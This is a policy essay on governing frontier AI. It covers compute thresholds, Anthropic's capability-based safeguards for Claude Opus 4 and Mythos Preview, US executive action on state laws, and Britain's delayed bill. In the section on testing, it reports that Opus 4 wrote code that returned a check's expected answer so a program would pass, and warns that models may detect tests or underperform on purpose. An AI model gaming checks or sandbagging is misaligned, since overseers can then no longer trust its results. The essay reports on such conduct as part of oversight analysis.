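### Hooker's critique and the replies

Six months before R1, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, by the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". On a public leaderboard of open models, Hooker found a growing number of large models that scored below the best small ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because it uses parameters rather than training operations, and a small model can train on much more text than a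 large one.

Hooker's other objections do not depend on the leaderboard. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can show that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, get worse as models grow, but they appear in models far below either threshold. She suggested a threshold that adjusts each year to cover models above a set percentile, scored on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. It would not become outdated as a fixed number does, but it would cover the same share of models each year regardless of how dangerous they were.

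Defenders of the thresholds reply that the most capable models still use the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this case in late 2024, when it was largely true of language models. GPT-5 was an exception the next year. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-4 used about a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so most of those models were below it. The European threshold was low enough to cover a model with half of GPT-4's compute.

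The evidence since then favours the defenders somewhat more. Training compute has started growing again, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This includes running its models for customers, so it does not show how much went into any one model. But Anthropic would have little reason to spend so much if it could get the same results on V3's budget.

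A second argument for compute thresholds is that mistakes in a first filter do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a law only requires developers to register or report, the worst outcome is that some companies do more paperwork than intended. Until governments can evaluate models well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable measures. Transformer adds that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin start-ups and waste effort on thousands of harmless models.

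These are good answers to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. R1 illustrates the opposite error, which is covering too few. If a threshold misses a dangerous model, it gives nobody a reason to test it. Transformer suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and inference as well, or covering any model that performs like one above the threshold. It admitted that the performance clause was "a bit of a fudge". California's legislators had already put such a clause in SB 1047 and removed it because developers could not tell whether it covered them.

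Lawmakers can also set the threshold lower from the start. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30, and suggests a safety buffer to allow for them. If models become worrying at 10^26 operations, dividing by 30 gives a threshold of 3.3 × 10^24, the same as V3's estimated training compute.

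Finally, a government can revise the threshold if it has given someone the power to do so. In the United States, Congress could speed up revisions by letting an agency put a new threshold into effect before taking public comments. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold left unchanged for two years will be nine times too high for its original purpose.

### Whether to lower or raise the threshold

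*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that if more efficient training lets developers build a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, governments must lower the threshold. They would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were one day enough to train such a model, regulation based on compute would probably become unworkable.

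The growing number of covered models is a reason not to lower the threshold. Kumar and Manning warn that, even with fixed thresholds, the increase could strain governments and burden many more developers. If legislators divided the 10^26 threshold by three each year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, almost the European figure. In Kumar and Manning's middle forecast for the end of 2028, that change would roughly double the number of covered models, from 81 to about 165. It would also bring in developers with smaller budgets, who can least afford the duties.

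Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. If the aim is to discover new dangers, officials need to see the largest models first, and the threshold can rise as they find that a given scale is harmless. Controlling a known danger requires covering every model that has it, so the threshold has to fall as such models get cheaper. Transformer's defence of thresholds covers only the first aim and leaves the longer-term question open. A single threshold cannot serve both aims for long, though a law could use a high one for testing and a lower one for a few duties that cost little to meet.

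### Models on small budgets

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that a large compute budget will eventually bring little advantage. "Meek" models are those that developers train or run on a small, fixed budget. The argument starts from a scaling law for a model's loss, or prediction error:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by 30%, so the gains keep shrinking. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations lowers the loss by 0.061, but going from 10^26 to 10^27 lowers it by only 0.030.

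In their model, the leading company increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, while the meek developer always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The gap in loss between them peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

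The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had been catching up with the best models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But a threshold concerns training, and a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train. When the researchers compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap to the best models seemed to stay constant or grow, although they call those data inconclusive.

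A small difference in error rate can also matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 13%. Gundlach and colleagues accept that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps. They are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, where a model can go beyond imitating human text.

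### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* looked at open-weight models that can run on a personal computer and concluded that frontier abilities were likely to become widely available and unrestricted less than a year after they first appear, which complicates regulators' choices.

Suppose a law covers the first model to show a dangerous ability, and the developer finds the problem in testing and adds safeguards. Less than a year later, an open model may have the same ability, and its users can remove any safeguards. The law covers this second model only if its training compute is also above the threshold. Two open models of 2025 were well below it. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an online discussion, estimates that an updated R1 and Kimi K2 each used about 3 × 10^24 operations in pre-training.

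The first warning is still useful if someone acts on it in time. A software company that learns what a new model can do may have less than a year to fix its products before attackers can download a similar model.

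## Thresholds based on what a model can do: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it can cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's R1 as easily as an expensive one. AI companies have more experience with such thresholds than governments do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, says these company frameworks are among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

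### From a feared harm to a rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4. The harms it addresses include mass death from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Anthropic worried most about biological weapons because they could start a pandemic.

A model reaches the policy's threshold for this harm, called CBRN-3, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic's staff chose tests for this ability and decided which scores would worry them. Crossing the threshold triggers the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, one step above the ASL-2 safeguards on every earlier Claude model.

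The burden of proof is on the developer. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to:

- argue convincingly that it had considered the likeliest ways of causing the harm
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- try to draw those skills out as a realistic attacker would, using a version without safeguards
- forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests

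If it could not make this case, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

Compute still partly determined when to test. Full testing was due once a model's effective compute, measured by its performance on relevant tasks, had grown fourfold since the last full round, or once six months of other improvements had accumulated.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, works in much the same way. Models that reach its "High" level need safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. OpenAI set formal levels for hacking ability, while Anthropic only monitored it, partly because the same ability might help defenders.

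### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, without having established that the model needed them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic published the main biological test results in the models' system card, a report on their abilities and safety:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
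|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the unaided score, serious from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks, five attempts each | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
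| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. One virology score was above the upper threshold, but the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the weapons questions. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 for three days found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

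In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The first group averaged 25% and the second 63%, so the model improved scores about 2.5-fold.

That is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. With such small groups, this was a sensible reading. If the unaided group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. The trial could hardly have shown that the model was over the upper threshold, though. With an unaided score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. (Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference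 between the two scores.)

Anthropic had reasons for the decision besides the tests. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards working before it needed them, and to start improving them in use.

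The most visible safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To protect the model's weights from theft, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, and the company would have a chance to notice.

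These precautions had drawbacks, since classifiers use extra compute and sometimes block harmless questions. But Opus 4 stayed on general sale, and Anthropic reserved the right to relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. Both facts make it easier to justify acting on weak evidence.

The evidence was also weak, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how well gains in the trial would translate into real ones. Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the same question for AI companies' biological tests in general, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

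### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but decided not to make generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia in the first group.

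Anthropic's policy did not require this restriction, because it had no threshold for hacking. The company acted on its own judgment of the test results.

Hacking a program involves finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner does not want. Anthropic worried most about the exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into building blocks and combine these into a complete attack. It calls this a main reason Anthropic released the model cautiously.

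The best outside check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

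Some sceptics had called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a difference between them.

The British government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In the Cooling Tower simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model did so. But it could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

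The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the partners' total at more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. A start-up showed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

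So there was good evidence for a jump in the ability that Anthropic said worried it most, but outsiders had to wait for much of that evidence. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, published soon after the announcement, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Restricting access limits misuse, but it also means that fewer people can check the reason for the restriction.

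### What the US government did

The federal government had no statutory threshold for such models. According to Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed the Trump administration's view of whether it should be involved at all.

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 but held off because he worried it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The draft had asked for access to new models 14 to 90 days before release. On 2 June he signed "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which reduced this to at most 30 days, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order*.

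The order covers models with "advanced cyber capabilities" (quoted in Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, runs the classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Because the benchmarks are secret, developers can't easily train a model specifically for the tests, but they also can't tell in advance whether a model will be covered. The review is voluntary, and the order creates no licence, permit or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

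The government already had a body that tests models before release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Major developers have signed voluntary agreements that let CAISI test their models for risks involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such reviews in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new reviews to draw on CAISI because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. But CAISI cannot force a developer to submit a model, and it cannot block a release.

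On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power: export controls, the rules that keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models it had just released, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the second of them for general use. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The firm advised other developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

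Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Access returned on 1 July.

The episode showed that the government could halt a commercial model within days of its release. But officials had no public threshold that Anthropic, its customers or a court could use to check the decision, and they had not said publicly what test result would end the ban. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic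 to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### The case for a capability threshold in law

A statute could set out that process by naming the ability, the kind of evidence that counts and the official who decides. Developers would then know what they had to show and could appeal the decision.

A law based on capability would also serve its purpose more directly than one based on compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 both took more than 10^26 operations to train, so a compute threshold at that level would treat them alike, regardless of what each can do with a virus. It would also miss a small model that had learned the same skills from a larger one. A capability threshold would cover that model if somebody tested it, and legislators would not have to revise the threshold whenever training became more efficient.

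Under a capability threshold, developers can also match safeguards to the danger, whereas a compute threshold doesn't indicate which requests to block. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers blocked help with biological weapons and almost nothing else.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, urges policymakers to treat Mythos and the growth of AI hacking as a national security risk that needs urgent action. If a test reveals a new ability before a model's general release, defenders can repair their software in the meantime, as the Glasswing partners did.

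### Late results and worn-out tests

A capability threshold cannot trigger duties that must start before training, because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic partly dealt with this by monitoring models during pre-training. If a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would pause training until that security was in place. Testing also takes longer as a model approaches the threshold, and Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it put the model on sale.

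Meanwhile, models are improving quickly. METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than triples in six months, the longest interval that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed before a new round of full tests.

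Results also depend on how many attempts the testers allow. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 0.81. The company preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which answer was right. For hacking, the best attempt is often the better measure, because an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. A law that set a passing score without fixing the number of attempts would let developers choose the figure that suited them.

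Testers can also run inadequate tests by accident. Anthropic's public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 admission that some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

Some tests also became less useful as models improved. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average on the virology questions with images, so that test could no longer help show that later models lacked dangerous capabilities. For one programming task, Anthropic had decided that success in fewer than 20% of attempts would show that a model could not do software work that takes a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 33%, and Anthropic stopped using the task for that purpose.

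By February 2026 the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its best model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, and said its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". If developers cannot rule out dangerous capabilities in any frontier model, a rule that treats uncertain models as dangerous will cover all of them, and its threshold will no longer distinguish between them.

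Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer details which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. Hacking still has no threshold of its own. Anthropic reworded the definition of automated research in April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

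The policy also warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model that recognised a test could do badly on purpose, so a low score would not show that it lacked the ability being tested. In a simpler case of test detection, Opus 4 wrote code that identified which automatic check was running on a program and returned the expected answer, so that the program would pass. This shows that a test score can misrepresent what a model has done, but it is not evidence that Opus 4 hid an ability, because the trick made its work look better.

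### Companies that grade themselves

Under both versions of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether the evidence is good enough. The company can also rewrite the policy. In May 2025, the month it first used ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that its security prevent theft by employees with access to the weights. It did not need outside approval for this change. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the biological threat came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which they could do without stealing the weights.

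The February 2026 rewrite made larger changes. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument also supports legislation, since a law can bind competitors at the same time. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is adequate.

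For now, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. Some federal bills would give outside verifiers a legal role.

METR carried out a review of this kind in October 2026, examining Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring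 was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

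## Waiting to legislate: the proposed ban on state AI laws and Britain's delayed bill

Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nine months earlier, it had nearly stopped the states from enforcing their own AI laws. Many supporters of that plan thought it was too soon to regulate. Britain's government took the opposite view in 2024 and promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has yet to pass any.

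### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed would have been unenforceable until 2035.

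The Senate could pass the budget bill with a simple majority only if every part of it concerned federal money. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state that turned down the money could have kept enforcing its AI laws.

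The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, but the deal collapsed on the final night of voting (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). In a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, she said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

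On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal failed. Some who voted for removal were also open to a single national rule. Blackburn wanted Congress to legislate first, and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with her, said the vote would allow work on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

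### Preemption

Preemption is the power of federal law to displace state law on the same matter. It rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing into a statute what states may not do. Courts can also find that federal law impliedly preempts a state law, for example because nobody could obey both.

Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples of express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from regulating air fares, routes and services. The Clean Air Act restricts state rules on emissions from new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. The airline law is the closer precedent for the moratorium, since Congress removed federal economic controls and stopped the states from replacing them with their own. But federal safety rules for aircraft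 stayed in force, and frontier AI had no equivalent federal rules in 2025.

A federal law can set a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force, or a ceiling, which overrides them. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes this choice as one of the main AI disputes facing the Congress that convenes in January 2027. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act already disagree about it.

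### The executive order of December 2025

After the moratorium failed, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and assigns tasks to federal agencies. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so each task relies on courts, federal funding or a later act of Congress.

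| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still missing in June |
| Commerce Department notice denying some broadband funds to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter models' "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final in late November |
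| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Stalled without the list |
| Proposal to Congress for a preemptive law | None | Published on 20 March |

The broadband threat covered an estimated $21 billion, according to Mondaq's *March 2026*, so it could be much stronger than Cruz's version, which covered $500 million. But the threat depends on the missing list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of quickly writing novel policies that would survive in court.

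The FTC's proposal relies on the federal law that forbids businesses to deceive consumers. The commission argues that if a state makes a developer change a model's accurate answers to avoid a discriminatory result, the developer may have to deceive its users, so the state law conflicts with federal law. It therefore described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". But the commission's concern is with undisclosed changes, and a developer that told users about a change would have a good case that it had deceived nobody. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also denies that the FTC has any authority to preempt state law.

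Colorado's law was the only one the order singled out. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, the department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department did not rely on the FTC's theory.

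No court decided the question. On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers. In EPIC's view, the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). This is the administration's clearest success so far, though Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once before the lawsuit.

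In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case concerns a frontier-model law. The White House did try informally to stop a Utah Republican's bill on safety plans for frontier models, calling it "unfixable" in a memo to the state's legislators (Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026)).

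States have kept passing AI laws despite the order. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen found no simple pattern by party or by the broadband money at stake, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the order caused.

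The subjects changed too. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared, while 14 laws on companion chatbots passed, eight of them in Republican-controlled states. The order's proposal for Congress to preempt state laws had exempted child safety, so legislators may have turned to subjects that looked safe from federal challenge.

### The case for waiting

Trump made much of the argument for waiting in the order itself, writing that "We remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution" and that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Vice President JD Vance had given a similar warning at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. On this view, the worst risks are still speculative, and a rule written around today's models will constrain designs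 nobody has thought of yet.

The history of compute thresholds gives this argument some support. Legislators took the 10^26 threshold from an executive order that never explained it, and within two years reasoning models had weakened the link between training compute and ability. But a threshold that becomes outdated can also be too weak, and a poor threshold does not show that the risk it was meant to address is imaginary.

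A second argument is that regulation protects large companies from small ones. Trump warned in his order that 50 sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups. According to Prentzel (2026), in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*, the Justice Department claimed in its complaint against Colorado that the law would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups". Compliance does have fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily. But the three state frontier laws spare smaller developers their heavier duties, and all use the same thresholds. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws create a national standard before Congress does. The objection to a patchwork of rules is stronger against the many state laws on chatbots, insurance and hiring, which differ more.

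Supporters of waiting also argue that existing law already covers most harms. The White House's legislative proposal of March 2026 would rely on existing agencies rather than a new AI regulator (Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*). The argument is a reasonable objection to a law like Colorado's, because discrimination in hiring and housing was illegal before AI. It is less convincing for frontier models. When officials wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they used export controls, which concern foreign buyers rather than safety.

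The last argument concerns competition with China. "There's only going to be one winner here", Trump said as he signed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). He added that one hostile US state could block a company that needed 50 approvals. How much a rule slows a company depends on what it requires. A duty to publish a safety framework will hardly slow a company with Anthropic's budget. A ban on release, or a federal approval that takes months, could significantly reduce its lead, but none of the state frontier laws requires an approval.

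### Britain's promised bill

Britain's Labour Party won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the legislation by at least a year because they wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright.

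Meanwhile, Britain built up its ability to test models. The previous government, which was Conservative, had founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. To recruit people who could work at an AI company, the government exempted the institute from the normal limits on civil service pay. The institute has advertised technical jobs paying up to £145,000, about half of which is an allowance on top of the ordinary salary. Its budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year its American counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

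Britain has officials who can assess a frontier model, which many regulators lack, but no law requires developers to submit one. The institute therefore depends on companies' cooperation. Its tests of Mythos Preview's hacking ability show how much it can learn that way, but not what would happen if a company refused, or released a model after the institute found a danger in it.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, inherited the promise. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. By October the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

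On 30 November, Burnham warned a committee of senior MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In response, he wants the G20 group of large economies to sign an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of these specifies which models it would cover. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be transparent, but he announced no AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces one.

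There are practical reasons for this order of events. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law could not control a model that its developer never offered in Britain. But an agreement needs the consent of governments that may not want one. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). If his government waits for that meeting, its law will come at least three years and four months after the promise. Training compute is growing fourfold a year, so the largest models would by then take about 100 times as much as when Labour took office.

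### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem behind both cases in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

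People who favour waiting stress that a technology's harms are hard to predict early on. A legislature in 1905, for example, would have regulated the dust raised by cars. Their opponents stress that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem, so he advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer choices whose mistakes would be easy to detect and correct.

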